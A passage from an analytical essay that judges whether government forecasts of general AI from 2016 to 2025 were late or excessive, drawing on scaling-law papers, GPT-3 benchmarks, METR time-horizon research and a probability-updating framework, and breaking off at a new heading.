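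The council also misdescribed Müller and Bostrom's survey. It called the respondents AI researchers, though 20 of them were philosophers, and it replaced the survey's phrase "most human professions" with "human-level General AI". It reported that 80% of respondents expected general AI eventually, but that figure doesn't appear in the paper. The nearest results concern respondents who doubted it would arrive. When asked for the year by which they would be 90% sure it would exist, 16.5% answered "never", and 17.8% thought no research method would ever contribute to it.

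The council also did not explain how the survey fit with its own forecast. Accepting both would mean believing that the chance of general AI was at most 20% by 2036 but 50% by 2040, a very steep rise in four years. The council had good reasons to give the survey less weight, such as the number of AGI enthusiasts in the sample, but it mentioned only that the predictions were highly uncertain.

Informed people at the time mostly approved of the forecast. Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at Edinburgh, praised the council for introducing "a note of sanity" in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, written in November 2016. Bundy saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards AGI would improve. Hibbard disagreed about the stakes, but an official who shared Bundy's view could have cited a large body of respectable opinion.

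### Later claims about the report

The council explained the singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself until it leaves people far behind, and gave its reasons for not basing policy on it. Bundy's statement that the council "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity is therefore not quite right.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from present harms. To show how officials used to think, he says that US government documents, "e.g. from 2016", never list societal collapse among the risks of AI. He doesn't name the document, but if he means the council's report, the claim is wrong as stated, because the council described a scenario in which people lose control of their destiny "at best" and become extinct "at worst".

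He is right about the emphasis. The council called such risks speculative, linked them with science fiction and told the government to concentrate on security, privacy and safety. But officials had considered the danger years before the companies' public warnings of 2023 and decided it shouldn't drive policy.

### The milestones and Recommendation 10

President Obama gave the best argument for waiting in an interview with *Wired* at about the same time. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", so that a later generation could see it coming and work out what to do. That approach only works if the government keeps looking, so monitoring is the most important measure in the council's report.

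The council had asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching. They gave three kinds of answer:

- **Broader tasks.** A single system handles a wide range of loosely defined work. The example was a robot that cleans a house as well as a person.
- **Fewer methods.** One technique does what had previously required several.
- **Transfer learning.** A system applies what it learned on one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn much faster to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, which makes this the natural milestone to compare with GPT-3, the language model of 2020.

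These milestones had weaknesses that anyone could have noticed in 2016. The council had defined general AI by cognitive tasks, but cleaning a house also requires hands, so an AI system could match people at all office work and still miss that milestone. Nobody had specified how well a system had to perform to reach a milestone. JASON reported that deep learning was already the main method for recognising images and speech and for understanding language, and that engineers could adapt a network from one set of images to another by retraining only its last layers. Someone tracking the milestones could have reported progress on two of them within months, without knowing whether that should change the forecast.

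In Recommendation 10, the council told its subcommittee on machine learning and AI to monitor developments, "especially with regard to milestones", report regularly to senior officials, and update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. In Recommendation 12, it asked companies to tell the government when they expected to reach a milestone soon. The council thought this might become necessary because competition could make laboratories more secretive.

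The White House report set no interval for the monitoring reports and named no official to receive them. It was more precise about jobs, with Recommendation 15 calling for a further study by the end of the year. The timing was also poor, because Obama left office about three months after the report appeared and the monitoring depended on his successors.

It's unclear whether later administrations carried out Recommendation 10. A lack of published reports wouldn't prove that they dropped it, because the council asked the subcommittee only to consider informing the public. The subcommittee's papers would settle the question, and its members from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other departments should have received copies of any reports. If there were no reports, the government acted late by neglecting a cheap measure it had recommended.

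The council also suggested repeating expert surveys often enough to detect changes of opinion. Academics did this themselves. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Researchers asked a similar question in 2016 had given the same chance by 2058. Officials who relied on expert surveys alone would have had no reason to change their forecast by the end of 2019.

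## Should scaling laws and GPT-3 have changed official views in 2020 and 2021?

After 2016, the evidence that could have changed an official forecast came from experiments rather than surveys. Between late 2017 and mid-2020, researchers at Baidu and OpenAI showed that AI models improve predictably as they get larger, and OpenAI then built GPT-3, a language model that could attempt tasks nobody had trained it to do. An American commission described the future of AI in March 2021, the European Commission did so in April and the UK government in September. These bodies can't be faulted for missing corrections to this research that were published in 2022 or later.

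### A 300,000-fold increase in compute

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis usually called "AI and Compute". It estimated how much computation developers had used to train well-known AI systems, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. According to the analysis, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that period, doubling every 3.4 months. The researchers thought each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with that increase.

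Better chips explain only a small part of the growth. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records that compute would have grown only 12-fold at the traditional pace of one doubling every 18 months. The rest came mainly from developers paying to run more chips at once. The page also gives the doubling time that OpenAI first published, 3.5 months, and an evidence file from 2018 should contain that figure.

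OpenAI told policymakers to "get out ahead of these trends" in an analysis that also gave them a reason to hesitate. The first transformer, the forerunner of GPT-3, took about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute to train. Some of the most important advances therefore took little compute, and some of the systems trained with the most compute could only play board games.

### The curve of prediction error

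More compute matters only if it buys better models. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this for data at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on a small sample of data, then repeatedly doubled the sample. In every field the error fell along a power law:

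error = a × (amount of data)^(−b)

The exponent b determines how fast the error falls. Theorists had suggested values of 0.5 or 1, but the Baidu team measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The team also expected each curve to flatten eventually, because every task has some error that no model can remove.

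Language looked like the least promising field for scaling. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), projected that language tasks would need the most extra data because they had the poorest scaling exponents. An adviser who read it that year could reasonably have expected scaling to succeed sooner in images or speech.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted similar curves to transformers trained to predict the next token of a text (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*). They measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how much the loss falls when one quantity grows tenfold and nothing else limits the model.

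| Quantity that grows tenfold | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.050 | 11% |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% |

For compute, Kaplan and colleagues' formula is:

loss = (310,000,000 / compute)^0.05

The unit of compute is the petaflop/s-day, a million billion operations per second for a day. The loss is about 1.88 with 1,000 petaflop/s-days and about 1.68 with 10,000. A loss of 1.88 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 6.6 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 1.68 is equivalent to choosing among 5.4. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

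Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was ending, though they noted that it "must flatten out eventually". The formula predicted a model's loss but not what the model would be able to do.

### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI tested the curve four months later with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 extended the range of compute by another factor of 100 and that its loss departed only slightly, if at all, from the predicted curve.

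GPT-3's skills were more surprising than its loss. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to each new task by retraining it on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, in which the model's parameters stay unchanged and the prompt contains examples of the task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new question. Given a few ungrammatical sentences with their corrections, for instance, GPT-3 would correct the next one.

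| Test | Task | GPT-3 with examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0%, with documents to search |
| SuperGLUE | Eight mixed language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Answer school science questions | 51.5% | 78.5% |
| RACE (high school) | Answer questions about a text | 46.8% | 90.0% |
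| WiC | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

GPT-3 did better than specialised systems on some tests and much worse on others. Its score on WiC was no better than guessing. But most of the systems it was compared with had been trained for the specific test, and GPT-3 had not.

Arithmetic gave the clearest sign of a new skill. GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition correctly and 80.2% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Its mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1, also suggested that it was attempting the calculation.

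The paper describes its own weaknesses at length. A software bug had left some test questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. When the team removed the suspect questions, most scores barely changed, but they flagged two sets of results as possibly inflated. GPT-3 also contradicted itself in long texts and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Brown and colleagues couldn't tell how much it was learning new tasks and how much it was recognising tasks from its training. They also thought that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and that developers would need to add other methods.

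### From lower error to general ability

Someone who concluded in 2021 that AGI was near had to believe that more compute would keep lowering the loss, that a lower loss would bring useful skills, and that those skills would add up to general ability.

The evidence that loss would keep falling with scale was strong. Two rival labs, Baidu and OpenAI, had both found power laws for loss. GPT-3 was a real test of OpenAI's curve because Kaplan and colleagues had published the curve before GPT-3 appeared. Nobody knew where the curve would flatten, but a forecaster had little reason to expect it to flatten immediately.

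It was less clear which skills a lower loss would bring. A single chart showed average accuracy across 42 tests rising steadily with model size, but individual skills were harder to predict. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got less than 10% of three-digit additions right. The full model took about 13 times as much compute to train, which by Kaplan and colleagues' formula should lower the loss by roughly 12%, yet it got 80.2% right. A forecaster who knew the next model's loss in advance still couldn't have said whether it would learn to write software or remain unable to compare two sentences, and so had reason to expect surprises in both directions.

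The evidence that GPT-3's skills would become general ability was weak. GPT-3 handled a great variety of short language tasks, which was new, but it couldn't carry out a long project, remember what it had learned from one conversation to the next, or work reliably without supervision. No measured trend showed these abilities improving. Forecasters could reasonably guess that further scaling would produce them, or that they would first require a decade or more of new research.

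Experts were already debating this. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced such abilities. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

### Doubts about meaning and cost

Many language researchers thought scaling was the wrong approach. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Another paper that year argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", partly because doubling a model's size had raised the best score on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 points. Brown and colleagues answered this argument directly by showing that GPT-3 raised the same score by 18 points. Bender and Koller's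 argument is harder to test, because a sceptic can accept every score and still deny that the model understands anything. But an official has more reason to care about what the system can do than about whether it understands.

In *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (September 2021), AI100's expert panel still described all leading AI applications as narrow. AI100 is the Stanford-based study whose 2016 panel both the White House and JASON had cited. This description was fair for most products, but less so for GPT-3.

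The objection about cost was stronger. Ryan Carey (2018) pointed out within two months of OpenAI's analysis that experiments growing at that rate would quickly become unaffordable. We can estimate when from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, say $5 million, and put the world's hardware spending at $1 trillion a year. If compute grows tenfold a year and a dollar buys twice as much of it every two years, the cost rises about sevenfold a year. It would reach roughly $600 billion in 2024 and exceed the world's hardware spending in 2025.

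The trend did break. By the same counting method, GPT-3 needed about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, only about twice what AlphaGo Zero used in 2017. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once from 2018 to 2021, when the old pace would have produced about ten doublings.

Language models had grown much faster than that, from 100 million parameters to 175 billion within about two years, because they were catching up with the most expensive systems in other fields. They couldn't keep growing that fast unless companies started spending far more than anyone had before. A careful adviser in 2021 could therefore have expected language models to improve more slowly from then on.

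Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made the fullest version of this argument in January 2022, in a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made the old trend unsustainable, so progress would have to rely on more than extra compute. The paper came too late to inform any of the three official documents, but officials could have made the basic calculation in 2018.

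The cost argument shows that compute couldn't keep growing tenfold a year, but it doesn't rule out slower growth. If compute doubled every six months instead, the same starting point would lead to hardware costing about $7 billion in 2025, which a few very large companies could afford. Researchers who repeated OpenAI's count in 2022 with more systems found a doubling time of about six months. It would be unfair to fault an official in 2021 for lacking that figure, but an official who took the cost argument as proof that growth would soon stop was reading too much into it.

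### GPT-3 and the 2016 milestones

The 2016 White House report had already named success at broader tasks, the use of fewer methods and transfer of learning between tasks as milestones on the way to general AI, and had recommended monitoring them.

GPT-3 largely met the milestone of using fewer methods within language, because one model could attempt translation, trivia, grammar and arithmetic, though it was still worse than specialised systems at many of them. It partly met the milestone on transfer. The 2016 example of transfer was a translation model that learns a new pair of languages faster, but GPT-3 had seen several languages in training, so its translations are weak evidence. Its ability to unscramble words is better evidence, since the training text probably contained few examples. In one such test, it correctly removed random symbols from words 67.2% of the time. The result on broader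 tasks was mixed, because GPT-3 could do many kinds of writing but not physical tasks such as cleaning a house.

Anyone following the White House's recommendation would therefore have had something to report by mid-2020. The experts consulted in 2016 chose these signs because they expected to see them as general AI approached. By its own reasoning, the government should have raised its estimate after GPT-3, though nobody had written down by how much.

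### How far the forecast should have moved

The evidence available in 2016 supported a chance of roughly 5% to 30% that general AI would arrive by late 2036. Four years without general AI lower that range to about 4% to 25%, if the chance is the same each year. The next step is to decide how much more likely the new evidence was if general AI was on course to arrive by 2036 than if it wasn't.

A sceptic could reason that large companies would probably build fluent language models whether or not general AI was coming, and that Kaplan's curves describe text prediction, not intelligence. She might put the chance of seeing such results by 2021 at 30% if general AI was coming and 20% if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone more impressed might say 50% and 12.5%, a ratio of 4. A ratio of 1 is hard to defend, because it would mean a system that learns new tasks from a few examples was no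 more likely in a world close to general AI than in one far from it. A ratio of 10 is also hard to defend, because it would mean such a system was very unlikely unless general AI was coming, yet its developers expected the approach to hit limits.

These ratios cover the scaling laws and GPT-3 together because the evidence from the two overlaps. Someone who had read Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020 already expected GPT-3's low loss, so the only new evidence in May was what the model could do at that loss. Multiplying a ratio of 1.2 to 2 for the scaling laws by one of 1.25 to 2 for GPT-3's skills gives the same combined range.

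| Chance of general AI by late 2036, before the new evidence | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% |
| 25% | 33% | 57% |

The defensible range in 2021 was therefore about 6% to 57%. The top requires both the highest starting point, which came from a survey with many AGI enthusiasts, and the highest ratio, and few informed people were that confident. An outside forecast from the time falls nearer the bottom. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated how much compute a transformative AI system would need, by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was around 2050, and she gave roughly a 15% chance by 2036. She was forecasting AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which isn't quite the same as general AI but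 is close enough for a rough comparison.

Officials who privately put the chance of general AI before 2036 at 10% in both 2016 and 2021 were therefore updating too slowly. An outsider who knows only the 2021 figure can't tell whether an official did this, because someone who started at 5% and updated by a ratio of 2 would also be at about 10%. Officials should have raised their estimates noticeably, but those who started low could still reasonably call general AI before 2036 unlikely.

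### The case for waiting

A 6% to 57% chance of general AI justified some actions and left others open. Suppose ten analysts who follow AI research cost £15 million between 2021 and 2036, and their early warning would save £1 billion if general AI arrived. Employing them is worthwhile if the chance of general AI is above 1.5%. The whole range is above that threshold, so a government that didn't employ them would have acted late. Now suppose a laboratory to test the most capable models would cost £100 million over the same period and also save £1 billion if general AI arrived. Its threshold is 10%, which is inside the range, so careful officials could have decided either way.

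Binding limits on developers were much harder to justify, and there was a good case for waiting. GPT-3 didn't look dangerous in itself. Brown and colleagues had monitored forums where people discuss misinformation and computer fraud, and since the spring of 2019 they had found little experimentation with language models and no successful use. The next generation of models would also show, probably within a year or two, whether skills kept improving with scale, and the harm from waiting for that evidence seemed small.

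Officials also had reasons to distrust OpenAI's results, since the company had measured its own product and was selling access to it. This matters less than it would for a prediction, because paying customers could try the model and the earlier curves came from Baidu, a competitor. Finally, ministers and their staff were dealing with a pandemic, which left them less attention for anything else.

All of this supports waiting for better evidence before restricting companies, but not failing to collect that evidence. A government that expected the next model to settle important questions needed someone to examine that model when it arrived.

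### The US commission, March 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Its members, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

The NSCAI commissioners cited the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues in their *Final Report*, and wrote that five years earlier "few would have predicted" systems that produce text almost indistinguishable from human prose. They concluded that forecasting AI is difficult and that there was no slowdown in sight.

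A forecaster who sees faster progress than she expected should become less certain and also move her estimate earlier. Similarly, someone who expects a parcel on Friday and receives it on Tuesday learns that delivery times are hard to predict, but also that the next parcel will probably come sooner than she would have thought.

The commissioners' account of current AI also didn't reflect the GPT-3 paper they cited. In a footnote they listed the limitations of machine learning, including that systems are trained for narrow tasks, fail to generalise to related problems and need large amounts of labelled data. Two footnotes later they cited GPT-3, which was at least a partial exception to all three because it had learned from ordinary unlabelled text and could attempt dozens of tasks after a few examples.

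NSCAI was well placed to learn more. It reports that its commissioners and staff took part in hundreds of discussions, including with technologists and academics. One commissioner, Eric Horvitz, was chief scientific officer at Microsoft, which had supplied the computers for training GPT-3. Even for someone who doubted that scaling would work, an obvious question in 2020 would have been what Microsoft and OpenAI expected from a model ten times larger.

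Still, the commissioners gave no date for general AI and didn't call it remote. Their description of existing systems as narrow and fundamentally different from people was mostly right, and it was consistent with any probability in the range. Their stated belief was therefore not late, but it was too vague to help anyone plan for general AI.

VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* describes the commission's call for $40 billion for AI research, which the commission presented as a "modest down payment". It justified the spending mainly by competition with China, so the case for it doesn't depend on how near general AI was, and the range above can't show that it was excessive. The commission also advised the government to monitor progress towards more general AI and keep such systems aligned with American goals and values. That was the right low-cost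 measure, and it was reasonable to repeat the advice of 2016. But the commission could only recommend it, so Congress and the administration are responsible for any delay in carrying it out.

### The EU's proposed AI Act, April 2021

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021. It offered no forecast of general AI to judge, but it did contain a planning assumption, because its rules depended on each system's intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and required chatbots to disclose that they were machines. It placed no new requirements on most other systems.

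GPT-3 didn't fit that assumption. A customer could use the same model to rank job applicants, write advertisements or answer homework questions. Under the proposal, a small firm that turned GPT-3 into a recruitment tool would have had the duties of a high-risk provider, although it could neither inspect the training data nor change the underlying model. OpenAI, which could do both, would have had few duties.

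Officials could have seen this problem without believing in AGI. OpenAI had offered businesses access to GPT-3 since June 2020, so by April 2021 it was known that companies were building products on a general-purpose model. A clause dividing the duties between the developer and its customers would have been easy to draft.

In the Commission's defence, it had launched the consultation behind the proposal in February 2020, before GPT-3 existed, and large laws take years to write. The proposal let the Commission add new high-risk uses later, but that power suited recruitment software much better than a model with no fixed use. Parliament and the member states could also amend the text, and by November 2021 the Slovenian government, then leading the member states' negotiations, had drafted an article on general-purpose AI. The Commission was late on this one point, by months rather than years.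 Most of the other provisions addressed existing harms and could be justified without GPT-3 or any forecast.

### The UK strategy, September 2021

British officials made the strongest statements. In its *National AI Strategy* (2021), the UK government said it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Non-aligned here means pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. Officials said that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, and that concern about this risk was not limited to the fringes of the field.

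They balanced this by noting that AI had gone through repeated cycles of hype since the 1950s, with its promises perpetually "about 20 years away". That history is a fair reason for a low starting estimate, but it has no bearing on how far to move the estimate after new results. Some of the supporting material was also old. The links beside the passage on AGI include a 2016 article on existential risk, which predates the Baidu and OpenAI experiments on scaling.

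Officials had access to more recent evidence. The strategy links to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford's annual survey of the field. The report described GPT-3's ability to do tasks it had not been trained for as "surprising" and noted that the much smaller GPT-2 had mostly lacked it. The link proves that officials had the survey, but not that they read that page.

The strategy gives no probability or date for AGI, but taking the risk seriously is compatible with any estimate from about 6% upwards. The government's stated belief was within the range. Critics at the time could have called the language excessive only if they thought the chance of AGI was negligible, which the evidence didn't support. The strategy wasn't late either, because officials didn't rule out AGI in the near future or advise others to ignore it.

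Officials promised "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI". They also committed to set up horizon-scanning functions for AI safety within six months, to coordinate work across departments on long-term risks, and to study with defence and security agencies how to prevent catastrophes. These measures were cheap, easy to reverse and justified across the whole range. The government had put more than £2.3 billion into AI since 2014, and the ten analysts in the earlier example would have cost less than 1% of that over 15 years.

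None of the strategy's ten governance actions created a public body to test the most capable models. Officials instead hoped to encourage a market of private firms that check AI systems for their customers. The threshold for a public laboratory probably lay inside the range, so that choice was defensible in September 2021, provided the promised monitoring took place and someone was ready to reconsider when stronger models appeared. Parliament could first have checked the monitoring in March 2022, when the horizon-scanning functions were due.

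## Have official AI forecasts since 2022 been late, excessive or both?

In 2021 careful officials could still disagree about whether a government needed its own laboratory for testing advanced AI. In the earlier example, a laboratory was worth its cost if general AI was more than 10% likely by 2036, and the lowest defensible estimate was 6%. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. A sceptic who started at 6% would have moved above 10% if they judged these systems about 1.75 times as likely to appear in a world on course for general AI as in one that wasn't.

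British ministers acted quickly, setting aside £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on the most capable models. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He had warned that people might, in unlikely and extreme cases, lose control of AI, but said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. His warning was consistent with any estimate in the range, and the spending was worthwhile under nearly all of them, so neither was excessive.

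A critic who argues that GPT-4 was too weak to justify a summit in 2023 can't fairly cite its time horizon, because METR didn't publish such measurements until 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts that horizon at 4 minutes, meaning that GPT-4 succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a professional 4 minutes.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also said at Bletchley that she did not know how close machines that can reason were, since some people said five years and others disagreed (*Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*, 2023), though she gave a date eighteen months later. At the summit, she asked governments to support independent scientists who could evaluate the risks and speak freely about them.

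### The budget speech of May 2025

On 20 May 2025 von der Leyen argued that the EU's next long-term budget should be more flexible, giving AI as an example of what officials had failed to foresee when they designed the current one in 2019 and 2020. That budget left less than 4% of its money for flexible use. During the negotiations, she said, "we thought" that AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

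The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the basis of the claim. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually cited as its sources statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking her to withdraw the claim. It had 73 signatories at first (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025) and more than 200 a week later, according to Shrishak and Birhane. The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' claims marketing, in the opening reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025). They also asked her to check such claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

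The Commission denied that it was predicting human-level AI for the next year. It told RTÉ that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planners shouldn't be tied to forecasts made five or ten years earlier. This is a better claim than the one in the speech, but a different one, because the speech included an expectation about the next year, which is a forecast.

Some of the coverage exaggerated in the other direction, so a fair test has to use her own words. In MLex's summary, she claims that AI would reach human-level reasoning, but she had said "approach". Combs describes a statement about superintelligence, which she didn't mention.

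### The evidence file for 20 May 2025

METR's research on the length of tasks that AI can complete was two months old. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, ran each AI model about eight times on every task, and fitted this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^β)

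Task length is the time a skilled person needs to finish the task, and β determines how steeply a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model has a 50% chance of success on tasks as long as its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 10 to 15 minutes.

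The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. The current version of the paper also gives 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, but a file of evidence available in May 2025 should leave that figure out unless METR had already released it. In its public summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that the best AI agents couldn't carry out substantial projects alone or reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

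The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, but METR was fairly confident only that it was doubling between one and four times a year. Starting from one hour in February 2025, that range gives a horizon of about 4 to 160 hours (roughly a working month) at the end of 2026, while the seven-month trend gives about 9 hours. The horizon was measured on software tasks, and models did worse on tasks with messy instructions or no clear feedback. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), from the same month as the speech, estimates that models take another 14 months to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time.

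The file also includes results on the ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles test reasoning more directly. A person or a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score on the original test stayed around 34% until 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000. The o3 that OpenAI released later scored 53%.

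On the harder ARC-AGI-2, no model had scored above 3% by 14 May 2025, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. People succeeded in 75% of their attempts. The AI scores are low partly because the test's makers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. They show that AI lacked a kind of reasoning that most people have, but not that it had only 3% of a person's reasoning ability.

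The Commission also had the independent science von der Leyen had requested. After Bletchley, governments supported the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, in which 96 experts concluded that progress in the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had found no consensus on how to predict progress. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, added a late note to the 2025 report about o3's breakthrough in abstract reasoning, which he had thought out of reach until recently. He also noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 performed on real work. The EU's member of the advisory panel was Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

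Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s. Around the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that human-level AI could come by 2026 or 2027.

### What was she claiming, and how confidently?

"Approach human reasoning" could mean several things, and the file supports a different probability for each. Saying "we expect" something means giving it a probability above 50%.

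| What AI would do by the end of 2026 | Probability the file supported | "We expect" |
|---|---|---|
| Match many experts on written tests of science, mathematics and programming | 80% to 99% | Within the range |
| Learn unfamiliar puzzles about as well as most people | 10% to 50% | Excessive, narrowly |
| Match people across the full range of cognitive tasks | 1% to 15% | Excessive |

AI had almost met the standard in the top row. Bengio's note says that o3 outperformed many human experts on some tests. For unfamiliar puzzles, the jump on the original ARC test within a single year was a reason to expect another, but the 3% was a reason to doubt it.

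For the full range of tasks, the researchers' survey implies a starting figure of about 4% for the 19 months between the speech and the end of 2026, if its 25% chance over ten years is spread evenly. METR's extrapolation doesn't raise that figure much, because even the fastest trend gives a 50% success rate on month-long software projects, and most cognitive work isn't software. Someone who put unusual trust in the executives might raise it to 15%.

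The 2050 date in her comparison roughly matched surveys of researchers in 2016 and 2019, which gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by about 2060. But those researchers were asked about machines that outperform people at everything, which is much harder than approaching human reasoning. Part of the 24-year change in her speech therefore comes from comparing two different events. Experts who answered similar questions in 2023 gave a date of 2047, little more than a decade earlier than in the previous surveys.

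Her stated certainty was a separate fault. She didn't mention that experts disagreed, although she had described their disagreement at Bletchley. In the next sentence she said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which is hard to reconcile with her certainty about next year. She could have made the same case for flexibility by saying "Some experts now expect this within a few years", which the evidence on file fully supported.

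In the speech, she asked only for a budget that officials could adjust, and the case for it didn't depend on the AI forecast. She also cited storms, floods and heatwaves, whose timing nobody can predict. A reserve is useful if any one of many surprises occurs, so the AI forecast needed only a very small chance of being right to justify one. The proposal wasn't excessive, even though the forecast was on its more demanding interpretations.

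### Three executives as a source

The three famous executives' statements were evidence, but much weaker evidence than they might seem. Suppose a speechwriter initially thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will match people across the full range of tasks by the end of 2026. As in the earlier example, an executive is 1.5 times as likely to predict this if it will happen as if it won't.

| Predictions counted | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
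|---|---|---|
| One executive | 1.5 | 7% |
| Three, if each judged independently | 3.4 | 15% |
| What "we expect" would require | More than 19 | More than 50% |

Altman and Amodei run competing laboratories that use the same methods, and Huang sells chips to the industry. Their forecasts overlap, so the right figure is nearer 7% than 15%. "Next year" was also the earliest date Amodei had mentioned around the Paris summit three months earlier.

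Speechwriters can't assess every technical claim themselves. The Centre for Future Generations notes in *The geopolitics of AGI* that European policymakers often rely on outside sources because Europe has no leading AI companies. That explains a dependence on outsiders in general, but not the choice of three executives when a colleague at the AI Office had advised on an assessment by 96 experts.

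The writers may not have used these sources. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that at least one link in a Commission reply to a document request came from ChatGPT. The Commission said that it has its own GPT tool and that staff always oversee its use. The article doesn't identify the request. If it was the one about the speech, someone may have looked for supporting sources afterwards, and the disclosure would be weaker evidence of what the writers had read.

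The signatories were therefore right about the sources but less convincing about the content. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* summarises them as saying that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. METR's trend and o3's scores were empirical data, and both made such a prediction somewhat more likely, though nowhere near as likely as von der Leyen implied. The letter also contrasts the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast about a technology.

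### Testing the verdict in 2026

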